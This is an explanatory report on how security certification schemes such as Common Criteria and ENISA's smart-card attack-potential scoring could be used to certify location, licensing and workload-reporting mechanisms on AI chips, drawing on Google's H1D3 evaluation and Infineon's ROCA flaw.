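# Security certification schemes as models for certifying governance mechanisms on AI chips

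## What a certificate would have to show about an AI chip

Security certification is a formal check on a product by someone other than its maker. A laboratory examines the product against published requirements, and an authority then issues a certificate that buyers and regulators can rely on without repeating the examination. Such schemes already cover bank cards, payment terminals, encryption hardware and the recorders that log truck drivers' hours. AI chips are the specialised processors, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, that firms install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Researchers and legislators have proposed equipping these chips with governance mechanisms, which are features on or around a chip that let someone other than its owner verify or limit how or where it runs. Whether such features could be reliably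 certified is an open question.

Governance mechanisms on AI chips are difficult to secure because the owner has physical possession of the chip. A regulator that wants to know whether exported chips have stayed in the approved country must rely on a signal from hardware that sits in the owner's building and reaches the outside world over the owner's network. The owner can open the case in private and spend months working on the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the work on chip security has protected users' secrets from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, favours governance mechanisms and finds that chips already for sale have many of the necessary features.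 It also concedes that makers do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Treaties make the problem harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers rival states that would each accept limits on AI development if they could see the other side keeping to them, but that cannot agree on an inspector to trust with the details. The paper proposes using secure hardware as the trusted third party. That only helps if both states have grounds to trust the hardware, and a certificate would have to provide those grounds.

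### Three governance mechanisms

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip holds, and the server checks the signature and times the round trip. If the trip takes time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ satisfies $d \le ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Each landmark's distance limit defines a circle around it, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. Internet traffic is slower than light and takes detours, so practical schemes use a calibrated formula to convert delay into distance. This makes the circles smaller, but it also lets an owner with a private fibre line cheat by replying faster than the formula predicts, which makes the chip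 appear closer than it is. Adding delay is less useful for cheating, because the regulator can assume the worst about a chip it cannot locate. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more basic threat, which is that someone who can read the key out of the chip can copy it to a second device, leave that device in the approved data centre and ship the chip elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues expect location verification to be precise to about the level of a country. That is enough for export rules such as those in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would make chipmakers track advanced processors, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports.

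Renewable licensing lets an outsider stop a chip as well as monitor it. The chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence, a small signed file from a regulator or the manufacturer that is separate from any export licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into the licence, a meter that counts use, for instance in clock cycles, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip once the allowance runs out. The chip rejects forged licences by checking the issuer's signature against a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. A licence number that must rise each time prevents reuse, and a device number prevents one licence from serving many chips. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a "stop" command, so Petrie and colleagues regard a licence that lapses unless renewed as the only reliable remote off switch. The mechanism fails if the owner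 can falsify the meter or bypass the throttle. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans to propose a licence check for advanced processors next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

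Verified reporting of workloads concerns what the chip has computed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, but a regulator had no direct way to check the figure. With this mechanism, each chip would count its own operations and sign the count. Petrie and colleagues call the signed records receipts and describe how to combine them. If three chips contributed $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ operations to a model, a higher-level receipt can show that the total was below some limit $L$ without revealing anything else. To prove that it did *not* train a large model, a developer would need receipts for everything its chips did, including idle time, that add up to the capacity of its data centres. Checking that total requires a complete register of the chips, which no chip can supply. Owners might also disguise a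 training run as other work or divide it among several sites. A certificate could at most confirm the count, not the purpose of the computation. Searching a piece of software for holes, for example, involves the same computation whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

### Tampering, roots of trust and attestation

An owner who can extract a chip's private key, or change the code that uses it, defeats all three mechanisms. Engineers therefore try to concentrate the secrets in a root of trust, a small component whose keys and code all the device's other security claims depend on. The iPhone's root of trust includes code that Apple fixes in the processor at manufacture. That code runs first and checks the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the next, up to the operating system. CNAS cites the iPhone because mechanisms on its chips keep people from installing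 unauthorised applications. The example fits AI chips better than most because the person trying to get around the restriction is sometimes the phone's owner, and hobbyists have repeatedly succeeded.

The phone also supports attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. An employer that manages its staff's phones can request this statement and check a phone's serial number and system version before letting it onto the company network. The signature can be trusted only while the signing key stays secret, so any weakness in the root of trust also weakens attestation.

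Protection against physical attack comes in three forms:

- **Tamper evidence** shows that someone attacked the device. After some repairs with parts that Apple did not supply, an iPhone lists an unknown part in its settings.
- **Tamper resistance** makes the attack hard. The phone's deepest key sits inside the processor, where no software can read it out, so a thief needs laboratory equipment.
- **Tamper response** is a reaction by the device, for instance erasing keys. An iPhone can do this after ten wrong passcodes, although there the trigger is guessing and not a breach of the case.

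O'Gara and colleagues call a measure "tamper-resistant" if it makes tampering too expensive for some attackers but not all the relevant ones, and "tamper-proof" only if it defeats every relevant attacker. Tamper evidence is useless unless somebody inspects it, so CNAS considers it potentially sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. Tamper response can work where inspectors cannot go, but a false alarm might disable working hardware. If a sensor misfired once in a hundred years on any given chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have almost three false alarms a day. Sealed enclosures for AI chips have this problem as well as a problem with heat.

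Some attestation already runs on AI chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses an agent, a small program on the customer's server, to send readings to a cloud service. Nvidia also describes an integrity check in which its Remote Attestation Service compares a GPU's state with reference records. The company first offered this monitoring as an optional service, then made it compulsory on 30 November 2026 for neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the cryptographic check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, and that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify location during audits. The Decoder's earlier article, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, reports that the software infers location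 from network delay.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs by Nvidia's count. That figure shows how widely customers have installed the tool, but not how well it would resist an owner determined to fool it. Nvidia also designs the chip, supplies the agent and runs the service that evaluates the result, so a government that relies on that evaluation is relying on Nvidia. Certification schemes exist to spread that reliance over several parties.

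### Who does what in a certification scheme

The schemes differ in detail but divide the work similarly. The requirements come from a government agency, a standards body, or an industry group that relies on the products, such as the card companies in the case of payment terminals. The vendor submits its product and design documents to an evaluation laboratory, usually a commercial firm, and pays for the evaluation. The laboratory tests the product and writes a report. A certification body, often part of a government, reviews the report and issues the certificate. An accreditation body periodically checks that the laboratory's staff are competent and its procedures impartial. Some schemes also grade how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, which is different from grading how secure the product is.

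One weakness is that a laboratory that depends on vendors for its income has a reason not to be the strictest in the market. The certification body's review and the threat of losing accreditation are meant to counter this. Buyers usually favor strict testing too. A bank that issues a weak card bears much of the fraud losses, so it wants the certificate to be reliable.

With a governance mechanism, that last pressure largely disappears, because a regulator or a foreign state relies on the mechanism, while the chip's buyer may be happy for it to fail. More then depends on whoever writes the requirements, and for AI chips that work has hardly begun. Petrie and colleagues note that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest audits against new standards modelled on FIPS 140, the US government's standard for encryption hardware.

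The requirements would also have to protect the chip's owner. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip with a built-in way for government agencies to listen in. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy fears and partly because of weaknesses in the technology. Buyers of AI chips will want evidence that a location check does nothing except report location. The certificate would therefore have to provide evidence to both the regulator and the owner that neither can disable the mechanism or extend what it does without the other's knowledge.

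### Four questions for any certificate

A certificate from one field carries over to another only if its assumptions do. Four questions bring the assumptions out:

1. Who is the assumed attacker?
2. What lies inside the certified boundary?
3. How much effort must an attack cost?
4. What happens when a flaw appears after certification?

O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale with three settings to describe the attacker. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a great deal but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A cloud company that fears losing its supply of chips belongs in one of the first two settings. A state that has seized a data centre belongs in the third, and tamper evidence will not deter it. The number of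 devices an attacker has also matters. A certificate earned against a thief with one stolen bank card is weak evidence of security against an owner with ten thousand identical chips, who can ruin fifty of them while practising.

The boundary encloses the parts that the laboratory examined. For location verification, the chip's key and signing code might fall inside it while the landmark's clock stays outside. For licensing, the issuer's signing key is kept off the chip, and anyone who steals it can license every chip. Even within a single server, a reliable meter and a reliable signing component are useless if an owner can alter the reading as it passes between them. Owners can also take hardware apart and recombine it. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres.

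Effort includes both the work of the first successful attack and the work of each repetition. A software flaw common to every chip may take a year to find but almost no effort to reuse, whereas an attack that needs hours of microscope work on each chip is hard to repeat on many chips. How many repetitions the owner needs depends on the mechanism. To run unlicensed chips, an owner must defeat the mechanism on every one of them. If the rule instead caps how many chips may work together, O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to pass results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Attacks also become cheaper over time, as electron microscopes and the ion-beam tools that can modify a finished chip fall in price, so an estimate made on the day of certification will tend to overstate how secure an older chip is.

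Flaws found after chips reach their owners are hard to deal with because the owners have no wish to return them. Petrie and colleagues propose that the chip stop working unless its owner installs updates at fixed intervals, for example every three months. This deals with flaws in software that the maker can replace, but a certificate normally covers one exact version, so the updated chip is a product that no laboratory has examined. If the flaw is in code or circuitry that can't be changed after manufacture, the chip has to be replaced. O'Gara and colleagues find some reassurance in the short working life of AI chips, which they estimate at around three years, but until the last flawed chip is retired, the regulator would be relying on hardware that it knows an owner can defeat.

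## Common Criteria and the smart-card chip

The chip in a bank card must protect its secrets from whoever holds it, including a thief or a dishonest cardholder. That makes it one of the closest precedents for an AI chip whose owner wants to disable a governance mechanism. Makers of such chips usually seek certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The governments of Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States developed it to replace their separate standards, so that vendors could follow one set of rules.

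The vendor writes a security target, which sets out what the vendor claims a specific product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions. The standard has no fixed list of features that every secure product must have. Buyers or makers who want comparable products can write a protection profile, a reusable statement of threats, assumptions and requirements for a whole class of products, and each vendor's security target then follows it. The laboratory examines an exact product, version and configuration, called the target of evaluation. It checks only the claims in the security target, so a buyer may learn very little from a valid certificate if those claims are modest.

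### From security target to certificate: Google's H1D3

The H1D3 is a secure microcontroller for phones, servers and personal computers. It is a small self-contained computer that resists tampering. It checks that the device containing it starts up with genuine software, and it helps authenticate users and protect their data. Google based the H1D3's security target on the protection profile for smart-card chips, and the laboratory rated attacks using the smart-card method. An AI chip could use a component like this as its root of trust.

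According to *Certification Report H1D3 Secure Microcontroller with Crypto Library v1.5.2* (Mujal, 2025), Google developed the chip and sponsored the evaluation. SGS Brightsight, a commercial laboratory in Delft, examined the chip. The certification body was TrustCB, a company that runs the Dutch certification scheme in cooperation with the Ministry of the Interior.

Google's *Titan H1D3 Secure Microcontroller with Crypto Library v1.5.2 Security Target Lite* (2025) takes seven threats from the protection profile. An attacker might stress the chip until it malfunctions, abuse functions meant for other purposes, probe the circuits, alter them, pick up information that the chip leaks in normal use, force it to leak more, or exploit weak random numbers. Most of these attacks require physical access to the chip in a laboratory, which an AI chip's owner also has.

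The certified boundary includes the processor, its memories, the encryption circuits, the random number generators and the sensors that detect abnormal conditions. It also includes the bootloader, which runs first and cannot change because it is in read-only memory, and a library of encryption functions. It excludes the application that runs on top, which the security target calls embedded software. On an AI chip, the code that answers a location challenge or checks a licence would be this kind of application. To cover it, a laboratory would have to carry out a composite evaluation, reusing the H1D3's certificate and examining the new software and how it uses the chip. Brightsight prepared a separate document for laboratories that want to do this.

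The protections that the certificate covers would still be useful. Like an iPhone, the chip refuses to run software without a valid signature, so an owner could load altered code but not run it. The chip can also reject genuine but outdated software, which matters if an old version has a known security flaw. However, Google makes the "authorized user" responsible for using a dedicated area of memory to prevent downgrades. On an AI chip, the designers would have to ensure that this responsibility never fell to the owner.

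Some functions on the chip itself are also outside the boundary. The certified configuration of the 2025 version no longer includes one mode of the AES cipher and two functions for checking that data is unaltered. If a device relies on these functions, the certificate does not cover that use, even though the chip is certified. More generally, an evaluator works with a defined configuration and defined user behaviour, while an attacker may choose an uncertified configuration, trick the staff or attack the development site (TU Graz lecture slides, 2024).

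The evaluation covers development sites to some degree. Google lists its own offices and data centres, the TSMC factories in Taiwan that make the chips, and the plants where SPIL packages and tests them. Google gives its strictest protection to the physical design data and the photomasks, the stencils TSMC uses to print the circuits. Chips with debugging switched on get the next-strictest protection. For the 2025 certificate, Brightsight relied on earlier site certificates and audit reports and visited none of the sites.

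### What the laboratory tested

Brightsight first checked the design documents and guidance for weaknesses that followed from the kind of product or its specified behaviour. Its evaluators then reviewed the implementation (the chip's detailed design and the bootloader and library code) and listed potential vulnerabilities. They compared these with published attack papers and a confidential catalogue of attack methods. For each potential vulnerability, they ran a penetration test, asked for a change in the user guidance or found another way to rule it out.

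The evaluators also selected some of Google's functional tests, which check that the security features work as described, and watched them remotely because the tests need Google's equipment. Mujal puts the total test effort at 18 weeks, with 60% of the time on perturbation and 40% on side channels. In a perturbation attack, the attacker disturbs a chip while it is working, for instance through its power supply or with light, to try to cause an error they can exploit. In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out secrets from physical signals, such as variations in the chip's power consumption. The evaluators found no exploitable vulnerability.

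Those two kinds of attack account for all of the recorded time, although the security target also lists probing and altering the circuits. This is probably because the library had changed since the previous certificate and the hardware had not. A regulator interested in invasive attacks would therefore have to look at the earlier evaluations too.

The certificate holds only if whoever builds on the chip follows Google's guidance. Some key lengths the chip supports are too short to withstand the strongest attacker the certificate assumes. Mujal also advises customers to decide when they will need a new assessment, since attack methods improve. The most awkward condition for a governance mechanism is that the chip is "critically dependent on the operational environment" for countermeasures against specific attacks. Much of that environment is probably the software running on the chip, which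 the chipmaker could control. But the guidance that lists the attacks is not public, so an outsider cannot tell how much depends on the chip's surroundings. On an AI chip, those surroundings would belong to the owner.

Each new library also needs a new certificate. An earlier report from the Dutch scheme, NSCIB (2022), covers version 1.2.10 of the library, and the sec-certs database lists its certificate as valid for five years, until July 2027. Google still obtained new certifications in October 2023, June 2024 and June 2025, while the chip's datasheets still date from June 2021. The approach suits a component that stays the same for years while small changes accumulate around it.

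### What EAL4+ means

Brightsight evaluated the H1D3 to "EAL4 augmented". An evaluation assurance level (EAL) grades how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product and how much evidence the developer supplied. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels, each a package of requirements for documents, tests, development practices and vulnerability analysis. Vulnerability analysis has its own grade, AVA_VAN, which runs from 1 to 5 according to the attacker the product must withstand.

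| Level | Official description | Main additions | AVA_VAN grade | Attacker withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification and a search for publicly known flaws; the developer need not help | 1 | No claim beyond the search and tests |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and test results from the developer | 2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | 2 | Basic |
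| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More design detail and access to the implementation of the security functions | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a more precise notation, and a cleaner structure | 4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of the security policy and stricter security at development sites | 5 | High |
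| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal methods in the design and more complete independent testing | 5 | High |

The two scales do not rise together. Moving from EAL2 to EAL3 adds tests and controls but does not assume a stronger attacker, and the same is true of moving from EAL6 to EAL7. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that a developer is likely to find economical for an existing product line. An AI chipmaker adding a governance mechanism to an existing design would be in that position.

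Augmentation lets a vendor raise individual requirements without moving the whole package up a level. For the H1D3, Google raised three. The tests go deeper into the modules that enforce security, the developer must justify that its site security is sufficient, and AVA_VAN rises from 3 to 5. The chip therefore meets the same attack-resistance requirement as an EAL6 or EAL7 product, which is stricter than the one for an ordinary EAL5 product, while its design documents need only meet EAL4.

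The usual shorthand, EAL4+, leaves all of this out. Versions of Microsoft Windows have also held EAL4+ certificates, which assumed that any other computer on the network was under the same management and followed the same security rules. Those certificates are not evidence that Windows could resist a physical attack by the computer's owner. For a governance mechanism, "AVA_VAN.5" is the informative part of the label, but it still has to be read together with the boundary.

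AVA_VAN.5 also depends on a definition from outside the main standard. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, observed in *Scheme note 11* (2013) that the requirements for grades 4 and 5 differed only in the attack potential assumed, which was "moderate" for grade 4 and "high" for grade 5. The general evaluation manual at that time had no separate method for grade 5, so CSEC told laboratories to follow the grade 4 method with a stronger attacker in mind. The smart-card industry worked with laboratories and certification bodies to develop the points system that defines "high" in practice.

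### Scoring an attack

Attack potential is a points score for the effort that a successful attack needs. The current European rules are in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency. They closely follow the version that Brightsight used for the H1D3. The laboratory rates each attack on six factors:

- **Elapsed time** runs from under an hour to over four months.
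- **Expertise** runs from a layman, through a "proficient" person who can follow a set procedure, to an expert who can invent or adapt one, and then to experts in several different fields.
- **Knowledge of the product** depends on how closely the developer guards the information that the attack requires.
- **Access** counts how many chips the attacker uses up or has to try.
- **Equipment** follows purchase price. Tools up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialised and anything dearer is bespoke. A high-end GPU card is on the list of standard tools.
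- **Open samples** are special chips with some protections switched off, or with secrets that the evaluator already knows. They speed up testing, but a real attacker would have to obtain them, so they add points according to how well the developer guards them.

Each attack gets two scores. Identification is the work of finding the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another chip with the help of a script, a step-by-step description left by whoever found it. Open samples count only towards identification. If $i_f$ and $e_f$ are the points for factor $f$ in the two phases, the total is

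$$S = \sum_f i_f + \sum_f e_f$$

Suppose an expert spends six weeks finding an attack on a chip, using specialised equipment and documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement, and ruins fifty chips in the process. A proficient technician with the expert's script and similar equipment can then repeat the attack in three days on a single chip.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
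|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six weeks | 5 | Three days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Confidential documents | 2 | The script only | 0 |
| Access | Fifty chips | 2 | One chip | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | Not applicable | – |
| **Subtotal** | | **17** | | **10** |

The total is 27. ENISA's thresholds turn that into a rating:

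| Points for the easiest successful attack | The chip withstands attackers with | Highest AVA_VAN grade it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

The invented chip would therefore fail AVA_VAN.5. If the maker changed the design so that each repetition took five weeks instead of three days, the score for elapsed time in exploitation would rise from 4 points to 8. The total would reach 31, and the chip would pass even though the attack still worked. A certificate at AVA_VAN.5 means only that the laboratory found no attack scoring below 31 points.

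Suppose instead that the chip had stored a master key shared by every unit, and that the first attack revealed it. ENISA gives no exploitation points in that case, because the script can contain the key. The total would be 17, which is only just "basic". This is the method's strongest numerical argument for giving every AI chip its own key, as location verification already requires.

The laboratory does not have to complete every attack. ENISA expects an evaluator to spend no more than about three months attacking a product, and to estimate how long any unfinished work would take. The developer can challenge the points, and the certification body decides if the developer and laboratory cannot agree. When an evaluator has used open samples, the laboratory normally scores the attack with and without them and takes the lower score. These rules leave some room for judgement, and a small disagreement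 can change the result, because a chip fails if an attack scores 30 points but not if it scores 31.

### Where the scale fits AI chips badly

Adding the two scores makes sense for a bank that wants one number, but it can mislead a regulator. Suppose a team of experts needs over four months, closely guarded documents, more than a hundred chips and bespoke equipment to find an attack. Identification then scores 25 points. If a proficient technician with specialised equipment could repeat the attack in under an hour, exploitation would add only 6. The total is again 31, so this chip could also hold an AVA_VAN.5 certificate, although an owner could defeat several units in a working day. For an owner with ten thousand chips, the exploitation score matters more than the total, and public certification reports do not normally give either.

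ENISA describes the free sharing of a script between attackers as a worst case, because rival criminals might keep their discoveries to themselves. With AI chips, sharing would be normal, because the company that pays for the first attack also owns the other chips the script would be used on.

The limits on how many chips an attack can use cause a different problem. ENISA treats an attack as "not practical", and so beyond a high-potential attacker, if finding it would use up too many samples. For a product with 20,000 units, the limit is 1,025 chips to find the attack and 248 to repeat it. The limits never exceed 2,000 and 500, however many units the maker produces. A large data centre could supply that many of its own chips, although using up so many AI chips would be expensive.

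Secrecy also earns points. An attack can gain 9 points for identification, almost a third of the total required for AVA_VAN.5, just because it needs the developer's most closely guarded information. That might be reasonable when the attacker is a criminal, but it is less reassuring when the attacker is a state with an intelligence service. Letting rival states inspect a mechanism before trusting it would also mean giving up some of the secrecy that the score rewards.

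The scale also doesn't distinguish between attacks that score 31 or more. An attack that needed several kinds of expert, several kinds of bespoke equipment and over four months in each phase would score 44, even without counting documents or chips. It would get the same "high" rating as the attack on the invented chip that barely passed. A state that has seized a data centre could plausibly mount either attack, so AVA_VAN.5 gives little information about whether a chip would resist that state.

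However, ENISA does consider how useful a stolen key would be. An attack that takes a week is useless if an online system will cancel the card's individual keys within days of its loss, but one that takes a year may be worthwhile if the keys work across the whole system. ENISA suggests a general cut-off of three to five years, which is about how often card issuers replace a generation of cards. AI chips have a similar working life. A regulator that could quickly cancel a compromised chip's key would get more security from the same hardware, provided that it learned of the compromise, which an owner attacking the chip in private would try to prevent.

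### Time, cost and laboratories

ENISA expects testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months after the laboratory has finished its vulnerability analysis. It expects one to three person-months for a product built on a chip that already has a certificate. Brightsight spent 18 weeks, or about four months, on the H1D3, which is above the guideline even though this was a recertification. These figures exclude the developer's work on documents and the certification body's review. The H1D3's last two certificates came about eight and twelve months after their predecessors, but those gaps also reflect Google's timetable for changing the library.

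Prices are harder to find, and Mujal gives the effort but not the fee. In 2007 critics of the scheme told William Jackson, a columnist at Government Computer News, that an evaluation often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That figure is old and concerns evaluations in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of evaluating a secure chip today, and a worse one for an AI accelerator, which is far larger and more complicated than a microcontroller. If a laboratory could confine its work to a small root of trust, the cost might stay closer to that of evaluating a smart-card chip, but the certificate would not cover the meter, the throttle or the connections between them.

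A laboratory in the Dutch scheme needs a licence from TrustCB. The licence mainly requires accreditation to ISO 17025, a general international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, but the scheme also judges for itself whether the laboratory can do this particular job. Brightsight carried out the October 2023 evaluation of the H1D3 and both of the re-evaluations since. A laboratory that knows a chip well can spend its time on what has changed, but it also has more reason to keep a repeat customer happy.

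### From national schemes to the EUCC

European countries have traditionally run their own certification schemes and recognised one another's certificates through an agreement called SOG-IS. For most products, this recognition extends only to a basic level of certification. It extends to higher levels only in certain technical fields, including smart cards, where the participating agencies have agreed on detailed methods. Recognition outside Europe is even more limited.

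The EU is replacing this patchwork with the EUCC, a single Common Criteria scheme under EU law. Much of the technical content carries over. ENISA's rules for scoring attacks come, with only a few details changed, from a document by the Joint Interpretation Library, the group that wrote shared guidance under SOG-IS. The legal status changes more. The scoring method was an agreement among national agencies under SOG-IS, but under the EUCC such documents become binding once the European Commission adds them to the scheme's regulation. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025) page lists the second version, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies. At the assurance level that EU law calls "high", laboratories and certification bodies also need an authorisation, which includes checking that they can protect a developer's confidential information.

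The H1D3's 2025 certificate still belongs to the Dutch scheme, and the evaluation used version 3.1 of the Common Criteria. According to atsec (2024), a testing laboratory, schemes stopped accepting most new evaluations under that version after June 2024, in favour of the 2022 edition. The seven levels remain in the latest European edition, as iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026) page shows.

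### How evaluators share what they know

A points system is only as good as the evaluator's knowledge of possible attacks, because a laboratory can't test for a technique it has never heard of. In the smart-card industry, a standing group of experts from chipmakers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies compares attacks and agrees on how to score them. This group is the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL) Hardware Attacks Subgroup, or JHAS. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) drew on the group's evaluation experience.

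The group describes attacks at two levels of detail. The public document outlines the kinds of attack that every evaluation must at least consider. The confidential catalogue of methods, which Brightsight used for the H1D3, goes only to people the scheme trusts. JHAS also works through examples so that different laboratories give similar scores. Schröder explains in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* that the group invents the designs in these examples, partly to protect the makers' secrets. He also warns that an evaluator who cannot fully assess an attack by analysing the design must follow up with a penetration test.

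Sharing attack techniques makes chips' scores fall over time. The effort a laboratory spends inventing an attack counts towards the score at first, but stops counting after a date the certification bodies later set, because other attackers could by then know the technique. An unchanged chip can therefore score lower in a later evaluation. A regulator could learn from this that the chip had become weaker, but only if someone requests and pays for the re-evaluation.

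Similar groups have formed for other products. A separate expert group produced the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which covers equipment with a protective enclosure, such as smart meters. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and the software on them, has a working group that applies the JHAS method to software attacks. Its members are looking for ways to examine a large amount of code in limited time, a problem that evaluators of AI accelerators would also face.

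AI chipmakers could borrow the smart-card attack catalogue for a small root of trust. They would have to build much of the experience themselves for attacks on a meter or throttle inside a large accelerator. They would also need to tell competitors and laboratories about successful attacks on their own products. Card makers have accepted this disclosure, perhaps because a fraud technique that works on one company's cards may soon threaten everyone's. That incentive is weaker for a governance mechanism, because customers might welcome its failure.

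### Does evaluation reward paperwork?

The 2007 critics also complained that evaluation was mostly an examination of documents. They said vendors spent so long preparing these documents that a product could be nearly obsolete by the time it was certified, and not necessarily more secure. This criticism has some merit at the lower levels. A vendor that moves from EAL2 to EAL3 has to produce more evidence about its tests and development practices, but the product only has to withstand the same attacker as before. A buyer who looks only at the EAL number still rewards the extra evidence.

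Smart-card evaluation is the best counterexample to the complaint. At AVA_VAN.5, evaluators get the implementation as well as descriptions of it, and they use expensive equipment to attack real chips. The paperwork helps them, since someone who knows how a chip works can find its weak points faster than someone who has to guess. Brightsight's evaluators also had reason to doubt the documents, because they had to argue that each potential vulnerability was not exploitable. Such an evaluation is much closer to what a governance mechanism needs than a check that the vendor followed a good process.

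The reply is convincing for the physical attacks that JHAS knows well, but weaker elsewhere. Mujal states that the evaluation did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, only the way the chip carries them out. Researchers later found a serious cryptographic flaw in chips from the German maker Infineon that had passed high-assurance evaluations. Outsiders also have little chance to check the work, because the full evaluation report belongs to the developer and the laboratory and stays confidential. A foreign government deciding whether to trust the H1D3 would have a shortened security target and a 12-page certification report, and would have to rely on Google, Brightsight and TrustCB for the rest.

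## Infineon: serious flaws in chips certified at high assurance

Infineon is one of the three largest makers of secure chips, which go into passports, identity cards, login tokens and computers. Researchers have twice found a serious flaw in the encryption code that Infineon supplies with these chips. The first flaw, ROCA, became public in 2017, and the second, EUCLEAK, in 2024. The certificates covered the faulty code both times, so a narrow certification scope does not explain what went wrong.

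### ROCA: private keys that outsiders could calculate

An RSA key pair starts from two large secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$. The public key contains their product, $N = pq$, and anyone who can split $N$ back into $p$ and $q$ can calculate the private key. Cryptographers believe nobody can do this for a well-made 2,048-bit key.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues found in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that Infineon's library built its primes to a fixed pattern, probably to save time on a slow chip. For a 512-bit key, this pattern reduced the number of candidates for each prime from about $2^{256}$ to about $2^{99}$. An attacker needed only the public key, not access to the chip.

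The cost depended on the length of the key. These are the researchers' worst cases at 2017 prices, and an average key would take half as much:

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Rented cloud computers | Electricity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 | $0.002 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 | $944 |
| 4,096 bits | 1.28 billion years | Not practical | Not practical |

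The team confirmed the times for the two shortest lengths on real keys and extrapolated the others. Many machines can share the work, so an attacker with enough of them would not have to wait 141 years.

The library was in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria at EAL5+. The product title on one of the Common Criteria certificates, for the M7892 B11 chip, includes the RSA library and its version number. Key generation was therefore part of the target of evaluation.

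The laboratories' full reports are confidential, so any explanation of why they missed the flaw is partly guesswork. Nemec and colleagues state that Infineon provided the library only as compiled code, even for certification. Evaluators with only that code would have struggled to see how the library chose primes. But Common Criteria requires access to the implementation from EAL4 upwards, so this may describe what customers received. A likelier explanation is that evaluators concentrated on physical attacks. The library's defences against side channels and perturbation were one reason to use it, but the flaw was in the mathematics. A published method for finding primes on smart cards resembles Infineon's but randomly picks a value that Infineon kept constant, and it does not have the flaw. An evaluator who compared the two might have asked why they differed.

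The flaw had existed since at least 2012, and Nemec and colleagues blame secrecy for the delay in finding it. They also criticise certification for rewarding secrecy in attack-potential scores.

"The Return of Coppersmith's Attack" estimates that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Its sample from Estonia's public directory of citizens' keys covered 130,152 citizens with ordinary identity cards, and 71,417 of their keys were weak. All 4,414 keys in a sample of e-residents, foreigners to whom Estonia gives a digital identity, were also weak. Of 41 laptops with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can attest to a computer's software, 10 produced weak keys. None of the 13 payment cards tested had weak keys. Six of them contained Infineon chips but did not use Infineon's method of generating keys.

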